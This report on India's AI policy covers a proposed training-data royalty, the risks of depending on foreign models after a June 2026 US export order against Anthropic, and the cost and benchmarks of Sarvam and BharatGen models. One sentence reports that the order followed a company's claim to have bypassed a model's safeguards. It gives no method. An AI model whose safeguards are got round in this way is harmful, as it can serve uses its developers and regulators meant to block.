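#### What industry and authors object to

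Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted the law to allow training on lawfully accessed works without payment, unless the owner of a public page blocked it with a signal that crawlers can read. The majority replied that this protects large publishers but not small creators, who may not know they need to object.

The committee's licence would cover every lawfully accessed work, so two criticisms that are fair of separate deals with each publisher don't apply to it. BSA, a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that models trained only on smaller sets of licensed material could be more biased. The Delhi High Court remarked that training would be unviable if it needed licences from multiple sources.

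The cost to companies is a better objection. A royalty on revenue applies even to a company that is losing money, and an Indian start-up with a profit margin of 5 per cent would lose two-fifths of its profit to a 2 per cent royalty. The IT ministry supported the plan but suggested exempting companies below a certain revenue. The committee refused, because small companies would owe only small amounts.

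Authors and publishers object for the opposite reason. All the content industry groups that the committee consulted wanted voluntary licences, which would let them refuse or negotiate a price. The committee thought this unworkable because there are perhaps a billion copyright owners online. It is probably right, but its solution pays authors without letting them refuse. A novelist who doesn't want to help build AI would be worse off than under Nasscom's plan.

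*A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI* (Agrawal, 2026) argues that the committee designed a remedy without first showing that training breaks existing law. The ruling in ANI's case has since strengthened this objection. But Parliament can create a new duty to pay without finding that a company has broken the law, as it does with taxes. The ruling matters more for bargaining, because if training is already legal, the companies have no reason to accept a royalty unless Parliament forces them to.

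#### Where it stood in late 2026

Parliament did not seem close to doing so. When the working paper came out, the official Himani Pande said that a second paper, on who owns what AI produces, would follow in about two months. According to the LexisNexis copy of a news report, the government was then likely to propose an amendment to the Copyright Act. But Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the second paper had still not been prepared.

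ANI has appealed. It argues that India's list of fair dealing exceptions is narrower than American "fair use" and doesn't allow commercial exploitation on this scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). Two judges told OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December.

OpenAI is challenging a different part of the July ruling. Justice Bansal held that Indian copyright law applies even though OpenAI trains its models on American servers, because the copying begins with access to works from India. On 21 November OpenAI asked the court to rule that the law cannot cover training abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). If both appeals succeeded, developers who train in India would need permission to use Indian articles while American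 companies could go on using them for free, which is close to the opposite of what Kant wants.

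## What a country risks by depending on foreign models

Kant also warns that depending on foreign models is dangerous, a concern largely separate from their cost and the source of their training data. Even a free service can be cut off suddenly. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide for nearly three weeks. India therefore has good reason to have a model it can keep running whatever happens abroad, though it doesn't have to train one from scratch.

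Low prices can make a country more exposed, because they attract more users and leave less room for local competitors. Paying full price doesn't protect a country either. In July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended the email and other services that Nayara had paid for. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

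### The layers of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run or keep using without another country's permission. These are separate abilities, since a country that could not build a good model might still use one for years if it had its own copy. Srinivasan (2026) argues for a modest version in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, in which India "cannot be switched off" but doesn't need to win the model race.

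AI depends on several layers, and a country can control some of them without the others.

| Layer | What control would mean | Does India have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Making advanced processors, or having a supply that no other country can stop | No |
| Data centres | Owning and operating the buildings, machines and power supply | Partly, but with imported equipment |
| Model weights | Holding a copy of the trained parameters, with the right to run and change it | Partly, but not for the most capable models |
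| Data | Deciding who may collect and use it | Partly, but foreign companies hold most chats |
| Applications | Building the products people use and being able to change the model underneath | Mostly, though many products rely on foreign models |
| Law | Setting rules that suppliers must follow, without a foreign government overriding them | Partly, because US suppliers must also obey US orders |

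Chips are India's weakest layer. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, had more than 38,000 GPUs in June 2026. All of them were foreign designs. Outlook Business reported that Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, acknowledged that month that India still lacked its own chips and platforms.

American chip policy has also been unpredictable. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let India buy advanced chips only under licence, according to Singh and colleagues. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before it took effect. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to computing that foreigners use through the cloud, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026).

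India is in a better position on data. The Prime Minister's Office reports that AIKosh, a public platform, shares more than 7,500 datasets and 270 models. These are useful for building Indian models but give India no control over the chats that OpenAI or Google collects.

A cutoff would disrupt some layers of AI much faster than others. If the United States stopped selling GPUs to India, existing GPUs there would keep working for years, which would give India time to find other suppliers. If it cut off a model that Indians use over the internet, the service would stop the same day. Protection against a sudden cutoff therefore depends mainly on who holds the model's weights and who runs the computers.

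Indian law would be little help in such a case. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 8 October 2026 that a consultation paper on AI would appear within a month, but it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Even a law requiring companies to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model would not have kept Anthropic's models running in June. The American order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments.

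### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses it to defend software against attack.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the letter required a licence to export either model, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within the United States. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

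Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. All its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The stated reason was national security, but the letter gave no specifics. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed a model's safeguards. The official also said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identified the other company as Amazon.

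Anthropic complied but objected that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do everything that had caused the alarm. It supported a power to block unsafe models but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for using that power.

The United States restored access for its own organisations first. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

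In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

India waited much longer for Mythos. In early June, NDTV Profit reported that India was among the countries with access to an earlier version, according to The Wire. But *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that in July only the original Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, and India was still asking to join. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said it was testing critical software with other models that were 60–70 per cent as capable. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos by early November,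 according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

### How India reacted

The order came a day after the Indian software company Tata Consultancy Services announced a partnership to bring Claude to 50,000 of its employees. India was Anthropic's second-largest market. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes the proposals that followed. Mohandas Pai, an investor and former chief financial officer of the software company Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year, with each year's funding nearly five times the entire IndiaAI Mission budget. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones.

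Others thought India should still concentrate on applications. Outlook Business counts among them Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services. Both have argued that companies would gain more from applying AI than from competing to build the largest models. Chandrasekaran also chairs Tata's parent company, and the group has deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, so his business gains from continued access to American models.

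The Indian government tried both to become more self-reliant and to secure access to advanced models. It asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in its AI strategy. On 17 June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the G7 summit that democratic nations should have access to the most advanced models to protect critical systems, according to Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026).

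India also raised the matter in Washington, at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build technology supply chains that don't rely on China. India had joined it in February, but the June order made no exception for members. After the talks, Krishnan said American officials had given "an assurance" that they would not cut off technology they had already provided (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*).

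This assurance is weaker than it sounds. It is an Indian official's account of a conversation, and five days later the Commerce Department kept the right to restrict the same models again. It also doesn't cover models India hasn't yet received. Sobhan reported that in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. Washington could delay a new model for Indian users in the same way without cutting off anything they already had.

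### What the case shows

The order strengthens the case for building models at home, but for a different reason from the one Kant gave in February. His quoted remark was about companies that would charge high prices. In June, the company wanted to keep selling, but its government stopped it. An Indian customer can therefore lose the service despite having a good contract with a reliable supplier. Kapoor and Zutshi are right that countries can't rely on partnerships with AI companies alone, because the companies "are not sovereign players".

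The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few Indian businesses could have come to depend on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. Suppose that an Indian firm gains $1,000 a day from the newest model and $900 from the next best. Losing the newest one for 19 days would cost it:

19 × ($1,000 − $900) = $1,900

Now suppose that the firm lost every American model for a year, and that the best replacement was worth $600 a day:

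365 × ($1,000 − $600) = $146,000

These figures leave out the cost of switching, but they show why a short cutoff of two models is weak evidence of how much a long, general one would hurt. A long, general cutoff is unlikely while India and the United States are on good terms, and American companies would lose a great deal of business from it. Still, a country can reasonably insure against an unlikely loss if the loss is large enough, and the size of this one depends heavily on how good the replacement is.

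A second order could be worse for foreigners. In June, Anthropic had to cut off Americans too, which probably increased the pressure for a quick solution. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies must now consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If they introduce such checks, Washington could cut off Indians without affecting American customers.

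### What would protect India

India has four main ways to protect itself, and each secures something different.

| Protection | What it secures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| National model | Weights, and the skill to make new ones | The model may be much weaker, and it still needs imported chips |
| Open-weight models | Weights of the version already downloaded | The developer may stop releasing new versions |
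| Several suppliers | No layer, but less reliance on any one company | One government may restrict several suppliers at once |
| Foreign models hosted in India | Data centres and the location of data | The supplier or its government can still withdraw the model |

#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is the cheapest protection against a sudden cutoff. Once an Indian company has downloaded the weights and has computers to run them, nobody abroad can switch the model off. The company can also adapt the model to its own work. Gupta reports that after the June order, Indian companies were increasingly considering GLM-5.2 and Qwen, two Chinese models they could run on computers in India.

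A downloaded Chinese model can run on a machine with no connection to China, so it doesn't have to send data to the company behind it, as a Chinese app does. But the model may avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and a buyer can't inspect billions of parameters to rule out hidden flaws. Jaspreet Bindra, a co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, warned that the United States might see widespread adoption of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal. India could reduce this problem by choosing American or European open-weight models where they are good enough.

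For most everyday work, a model some months behind the best is a good replacement. TechRepublic notes that India has fewer proven alternatives for advanced programming, scientific work and cybersecurity. Having a weaker model matters most in cybersecurity, because attackers may have a newer model than the defender.

A downloaded model also stops improving unless somebody trains it further. If Chinese and American developers stopped releasing weights, India would keep the models it had but gradually fall behind.

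#### A national model

A national model guards against that longer-term risk, because engineers who have trained one model can train another even if foreign developers stop sharing theirs. But a national model is expensive, and it doesn't secure a supply of chips. It also protects users only if it is good enough for their work, and models such as those from Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, have to meet that test.

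Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, makes almost the same case as Kant. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports a November 2026 speech in which he said that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence" and risked becoming a "digital colony", and compared this to the colonial cotton trade. Raghavan sells a rival to the foreign models, so he benefits commercially if customers accept this argument.

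Kant may still be right about dependence. The June order supports him on that point, but not on his separate complaint about exporting data.

Sarvam's business is less purely national than the speech was. On the same day, it opened Token Factory, a service that runs both global models and Sarvam's own on GPUs in India. The global models are presumably open-weight, since Sarvam runs them itself. Customers who use them are fairly safe from an order like the one in June, even though Sarvam didn't build the models.

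At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that countries should be free to build their own models in line with national priorities, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). No government has seriously disputed that freedom, but it is unclear whether India can get the chips, money and engineers to build its own models.

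#### Several suppliers

Krishnan wants India to have "at least three or four" trusted sources for important technologies, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Having several sources works well against problems at a single company. In June, a business that had already tested its product on both Claude and a rival model could switch within hours.

It works much less well if all the suppliers answer to the same government. Suppose that each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance of a serious interruption in a given year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance of losing all three in that year is:

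0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

But if a government causes the interruptions by restricting all three suppliers at once, the chance is close to 10 per cent. The restriction on GPT-5.6 came in the same month as the order against Anthropic, so this is a realistic concern for the newest models. One American supplier and one open-weight model running on India's own computers would protect the country better than three American suppliers.

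#### Foreign models hosted in India

OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group the day after Kant's panel. OpenAI will start with 100 megawatts of Tata's data centre capacity, which could grow to 1 gigawatt. It says its most advanced models will run there and meet Indian requirements for keeping data in the country, including for government work. It describes this as part of India's "sovereign AI infrastructure".

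The arrangement would be only partly sovereign. An Indian company would own the data centre and the data would stay in India, but OpenAI would still control the weights. An order like the one in June bars foreign nationals wherever they are, so OpenAI would have to stop serving Indians even from a data centre in Mumbai. Keeping data in India doesn't fully protect it from American authorities either, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets them demand data that American companies control abroad.

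Kant's December 2025 hosting proposal has the same weakness. It might give India some bargaining power over companies with expensive equipment there, but it would not have kept Fable 5 available.

Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, made a similar point at the UN, saying that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions about AI. He wanted developing countries to be partners in innovation as well as customers, and he objected to their supplying water, energy and land while most of the profit went elsewhere.

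#### Choosing protection by use

India doesn't need the same protection for everything. Aneja argues in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026) that it should manage its dependence strategically instead of racing to build the most advanced model. The government seems to be moving in this direction. Business Standard reported in *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) that in November 2026 the government was considering asking critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones. That month, CERT-In was preparing to test software with Mythos.

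These policies are compatible. A weapons designer may accept a weaker model to keep secrets in the country and avoid a sudden cutoff. CERT-In needs the strongest model it can get, because a weaker one may miss a flaw that an attacker finds. The agency can limit the risk by keeping a second model ready and giving Mythos little sensitive data. A student who uses ChatGPT for homework needs no special protection, because another chatbot will do almost as well.

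## What India's own models have achieved

Indian engineers have trained several language models from scratch, and the computing for Sarvam AI's largest model probably cost less than $20 million. The models write Indian languages well and are cheap to use. But they are far behind the best American and Chinese models at programming and general knowledge, and one of them scored lower than a Chinese model of similar size on exam questions in Indian languages. Kant's conclusion that India should build its own models is therefore practical if he means modest models for everyday Indian uses, but much harder to defend if he means a replacement for ChatGPT.

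### Four meanings of "our own model"

A model could count as India's own if engineers in India trained it from scratch or adapted it from a foreign open-weight model, if an Indian organisation owns it, or if it learned mainly from Indian data. A model may meet only some of these criteria. For example, a team based largely in the United Arab Emirates made a Hindi model by adapting Meta's Llama models with 65 billion tokens of Hindi text, so India neither built nor owns it.

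Indian developers have both trained models from scratch and adapted existing ones. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, trained small Indian-language models from scratch in 2020 and 2021. When large open models such as Llama appeared, adapting them made more sense. Sarvam also did this at first, building its earlier model, Sarvam-M, on Mistral Small from the French company Mistral, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* says that Sarvam chose Gemma 3 for its translation model because Gemma split Indian text into fewer tokens than other open models did.

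Sarvam went back to training from scratch for Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, the two models it announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The other main developer is BharatGen, a government-backed consortium led by IIT Bombay.

| Model | Trained from scratch in India | Foreign model it started from | Indian owner | Mainly Indian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B and 30B | Yes | None | Yes | Probably not |
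| Sarvam-M | No | Mistral Small | Yes | No |
| Sarvam-Translate | No | Gemma 3 | Yes | No, apart from the adaptation |
| BharatGen Param-1 | Yes | None | Yes | Probably not, a little over one-third |
| BharatGen Param2 | Yes | None | Yes | Unclear |

None of these models was clearly trained mainly on Indian data. Kant's quoted sentence doesn't require this, since a model can be "made better" on Indian data that is only a small part of its training.

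Sarvam 105B was trained from scratch in India, but on foreign chips, and it uses a memory-saving design and a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published. Relying on DeepSeek's techniques is less risky than relying on foreign chips, because a foreign government can stop chip shipments but nobody can withdraw a published technique.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of more than ₹10,300 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026). It mainly offers developers cheap computing. Start-ups and researchers can rent time on 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 of Google's AI chips for under ₹100 an hour, compared with more than ₹200 elsewhere.

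The Press Information Bureau says the government funds up to 25 per cent of the computing costs of start-ups that build national models, through a mix of grants and equity. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar put the discount at 40 per cent and said about 20 start-ups received it (Kanchwala, *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). He said the money went to the cloud companies that own the GPUs, not to Sarvam. The two figures may describe different parts of the scheme, but under either one a developer pays most of its computing costs.

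During 2025 the government chose twelve developers to build Indian models: Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan AI, BharatGen, Tech Mahindra, Fractal Analytics, Avataar AI, Zenteiq, Genloop, NeuroDX and Shodh AI. Many are working on specialised models rather than trying to compete with ChatGPT. For example, Gnani.ai works on speech, NeuroDX on recordings of brain activity and Shodh AI on discovering new materials.

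### The main models

Sarvam's two models and BharatGen's Param2 use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a few of the model's many parts process each token. Sarvam 105B has 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses about 10 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation to run than its size suggests.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Indian share of training data | Licence |
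|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | "Substantial", no figure | Any use |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | "Substantial", no figure | Any use |
| BharatGen Param-1 | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 7.5 trillion | Over one-third | Free to download |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | about 22 trillion | No figure | Non-commercial use |

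The Sarvam figures come mostly from Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, and those for Param2 from BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026). The Department of Science and Technology, which oversees BharatGen, gives the one-third figure for Param-1. That figure is for "Indian content", which can include English text about India.

Sarvam's licence terms allow anyone to use and change its models and to sell products built on them. A bank that wanted to build a paid service on Param2 would need separate permission, even though taxpayers helped to fund the model. Param2 can take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, or a few pages of text, compared with 128,000 for Sarvam 105B.

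BharatGen's text model, Param2, has not been widely used so far. The government's AIKosh platform counted 94 downloads, although BharatGen's page on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, shows about 37,600. Kanchwala reports in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* that the model was moving into wider use by November 2026.

Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, a new version of its larger model, on 22 November 2026. A compressed copy runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital or a state government could run it in its own building. According to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, Sarvam also promised in July to release a model with more than a trillion parameters. In mid-November it still planned to launch that model "soon".

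Sarvam AI charges very little for Sarvam-105B, at ₹10 per million tokens read and ₹25 per million written (about 11 and 26 US cents). These introductory prices last until the end of 2026, and in April the model was free. Kant criticises foreign companies for doing something quite like this. But the model's weights are public, so if Sarvam raises its price sharply, another company can offer the same model for less.

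#### What a model costs to train

Sarvam's announcement gives no training cost, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use:

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 740,000 billion billion operations

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice. It would need about 515,000 hours to do this, which would cost roughly $540,000 at ₹100 an hour.

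That is the cost of one successful pre-training run, excluding failed experiments, synthetic data, post-training and salaries. In 2025 the government allotted Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. If Sarvam used all of them, the computing would have cost about $19 million at the same rate. The real cost of the 105B model is probably between these two figures, since the allotment also had to cover other work.

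Leading American companies have far more money. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Compared with the IndiaAI Mission's whole five-year budget, that is:

$81 billion ÷ $1.1 billion ≈ 74

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic won't spend all of that money on training, and the mission's budget also pays for datasets, courses and start-up support. The comparison also leaves out private money for Indian models. Sarvam raised $234 million in a round led by the Indian technology company HCLTech, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026), but adding that to the mission's budget only lowers the ratio to about 60.

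A company with a sixtieth of a rival's money can keep the gap in quality smaller than the gap in funding by copying published methods, avoiding known mistakes and learning from other companies' open models. Catching up with the leaders is still hard, because they keep much of their newest work secret and spend most on their next models.

### How the models perform

#### General ability

The results depend a good deal on who chose the tests. In Sarvam AI's own comparison, Sarvam 105B scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of almost the same size, on 13 of 14 tests. But on the overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Sarvam 105B scored 18 in April 2026, behind GLM-4.5-Air at 23 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 33.

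Both results can be right. Sarvam's list includes several mathematics tests on which it does well, and some on which all the models score close to the maximum. The independent index gives weight to tasks that Sarvam does badly. On a hard test of programming with command-line tools, Sarvam 105B solved 1.5 per cent of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5 per cent. Sarvam did better than GLM on tests of multi-step tasks with tools, and it has fewer active parameters.

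Sarvam 105B's worst weakness for public services may be that it guesses. A farmer who asks about a pesticide is better off with "I don't know" than with a confident mistake. One test in the index gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for "I don't know". On its scale from −100 to 100, Sarvam 105B scored −60, the score a model would get if it answered every question and got 20% right. The questions are deliberately hard, so an ordinary user would see far fewer errors.

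The gap to larger foreign models was much wider. LLM Stats' *Gemini 3 Flash vs Sarvam-105B Comparison* (2026) compares the original Sarvam 105B with a fast, relatively cheap Google model from December 2025.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 78.7% | 90.4% |
| Very hard questions across many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11.2% | 43.5% |
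| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 45.0% | 78.0% |

LLM Stats' *Kimi K2.5 vs Sarvam-105B Comparison* (2026) likewise shows the open-weight Chinese model ahead of the Indian one on seven of eight tests. Foreign developers have since released much stronger models.

Sarvam's November version is aimed at a different part of the market, which the company calls the "Flash-Lite" class after Google's cheapest models. It averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversation and tool use, compared with 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to Kanchwala. It also costs less than a fifth as much as the Google model when the prices of input and output are averaged. This is an achievement for a small company, and cheap models are what most call centres and government helplines need. But the scores come from Sarvam's internal tests, and the November version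 may have improved most in the areas those tests cover. The tests provide little evidence of its ability in advanced programming or science.

#### Indian languages

Sarvam ran its own test of its models in Indian languages. It wrote 110 questions in English and translated them into 22 Indian languages, in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 compared two models' answers for fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of its comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89 per cent.

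This is good evidence that Sarvam's models write natural Hindi or Tamil. It is weaker evidence that they know more about India, because the questions were first written in English and 60 of the 110 were about science, mathematics or programming. A model can win on fluency and script even if its answer is less accurate. Using another company's model as the judge avoids the most obvious bias, but Gemini's ratings may still be biased towards certain styles, especially in languages where it was trained on little text.

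Sarvam 30B's results on exam questions are less flattering. MILU, a test that AI4Bharat and other researchers built, covers eleven Indian languages and draws on regional and state exams, with questions on local history, festivals and law as well as science. The model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *sarvam-30b* lists a score of 76.8 for Sarvam 30B and 82.6 for Qwen3-30B, a model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. So the Chinese model answered more questions correctly, even though Sarvam paid special attention to Indian languages when training its own.

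The two tests measure different things, and which matters more depends on the user. Someone dictating a letter to a landlord in Marathi mostly needs good Marathi, while a student preparing for the Maharashtra civil service exam needs the right answer, even if it is worded a little stiffly.

OpenAI's IndQA, released in November 2025, avoids the problem of translated questions. Its 2,278 questions cover ten areas of Indian life and culture in twelve languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. OpenAI had 261 Indian experts write them and list what a good answer should contain. GPT-5, its best model at the time, scored about 35 per cent. The score is low partly because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own leading models had failed, but it still shows that even the company with perhaps the largest Indian user base had a lot left to learn about India. An Indian model that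 did clearly better on IndQA would be much stronger evidence for Kant than a win on translated questions.

#### Documents and speech

Small specialised models have a better chance against the large American ones. Sarvam Vision, which has only 3 billion parameters, reads scanned documents in more than 22 Indian languages. *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reports that the model was more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT on a public test called olmOCR-Bench. Because that test consists mostly of English documents, the result shows that a small Indian model can read pages very well, but it doesn't show that training on Indian scripts gave the model its advantage.

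BharatGen released a similar model, Patram 1.5, on 26 November 2026. It reads a whole page as an image, including stamps and handwriting, and flags the parts it can't read (Faisal, 2026, *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents*). The flags let a bank clerk check one unclear digit in an account number and trust the rest, which is more useful than a slightly higher average score.

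There is less comparative evidence on speech, but India clearly needs speech models because many people there find typing difficult. These models can be very small. The Department of Science and Technology describes a BharatGen speech-to-text model with 30 million parameters, about one 3,500th of the size of Sarvam 105B. Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* reports that IIT Madras, its AI centre Bodhan AI and Nvidia released open models for speech, translation and document reading in September 2026. Recordings of rural speakers are scarce on the web, so an Indian developer that pays people to make them can have data that American companies lack.

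### Whether Indian data gives an advantage

Kant assumes that Indian models can get better on Indian data. For text, the difficulty is that there isn't much of it. Suppose that Sarvam's "substantial portion" meant 10 per cent of the 12 trillion tokens it used for the 105B model:

12 trillion × 0.10 = 1.2 trillion tokens of Indian languages

Indian languages make up about 1 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, so a typical web corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 100 billion tokens in those languages. To get enough Indian-language text, Sarvam AI would have to train on each page about twelve times, find a lot of text that isn't on the public web, or generate most of the text with other models. Sarvam doesn't give the proportions, but it says it invested heavily in synthetic data "across all categories".

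Translation has filled much of the same gap in public datasets. AI4Bharat's 2024 collection of Indian-language text contains about 251 billion tokens, nearly two-thirds of them from machine translations of the English Wikipedia. A model can learn Tamil grammar and vocabulary from these translations, but it will learn much less about Tamil Nadu because the volunteers who chose what to write about were mostly American and European.

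Kanchwala reports in *'No Single Tariff Can Hit Us'* that BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, described more than 20 trillion tokens of "indigenous data". That is 200 times the Indian-language text in the web corpus above, and about as much text as some leading foreign models have used in all languages. At that size, the data is very unlikely to be text that Indians wrote in Indian languages. It may include synthetic text, or English text that BharatGen collected and cleaned in India.

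So Indian data helps most where it is rare and carefully collected, as with recorded speech and handwritten forms, though it also helps with fluent writing. There is little sign that it gives Indian models an advantage in general knowledge or reasoning, and the exam results suggest that a strong foreign model trained on more data of every kind can do better even on Indian subjects.

Kant probably had user data in mind, and it is a more serious problem for his argument because most Indians who chat with an AI use a foreign service. Sarvam's assistant, Indus, almost certainly has far fewer Indian users than ChatGPT. An Indian company can't improve its model on Indian users' chats until many Indians use it, and they won't use it until it is good. Kant's worry about free foreign services makes most sense here. A new company can get around this problem by selling to businesses first, and Sarvam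 already runs conversation systems for them.

### Models or uses

#### The case for a full national model

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, thinks India needs large models because small ones can't do everything. According to Business Standard, his company intends its trillion-parameter model for programming, cybersecurity, biology and advanced manufacturing. Foreign governments are also most likely to restrict access in these fields, judging by the American order of June 2026. A country that starts training its first large model only after losing access will be several years late.

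Raghavan also argues that AI for India must be "native to Indian languages", and says that 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Because foreign models have improved a lot in those languages, his argument supports making language a priority more than it supports spending money on a trillion-parameter model. The case for a model that large has to rest on difficult technical uses. Nothing Sarvam has released so far shows that it could match the leaders in those uses, though it moved quickly from adapting Mistral's model in 2025 to training its own in 2026.

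#### Nandan Nilekani's case for uses

Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, has argued since at least 2024 that India should not spend its money on another large model. He would let American companies pay for large models and have India use them to produce synthetic data and train small models for its own needs. He thinks India's opportunity is to lead the world in uses of AI, as it did with cheap digital payments.

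The economics favour his position, because a large model is expensive and can be out of date within a year, while a good system for crop advice or court records can keep working when its owner replaces the underlying model. India also has many unmet needs for such services and relatively few AI researchers. According to Business Standard, he considers voice the only practical way to bring digital services to everyone. Indian developers are relatively strong in speech technology.

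Nilekani's philanthropy helped pay for AI4Bharat's early models, which were trained from scratch, so he isn't against Indian models as such. His plan has two weaknesses. It assumes the large models will stay available, and many American companies' terms forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing one. Open-weight models largely solve both problems as long as somebody keeps releasing good ones.

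#### The case for small specialised models

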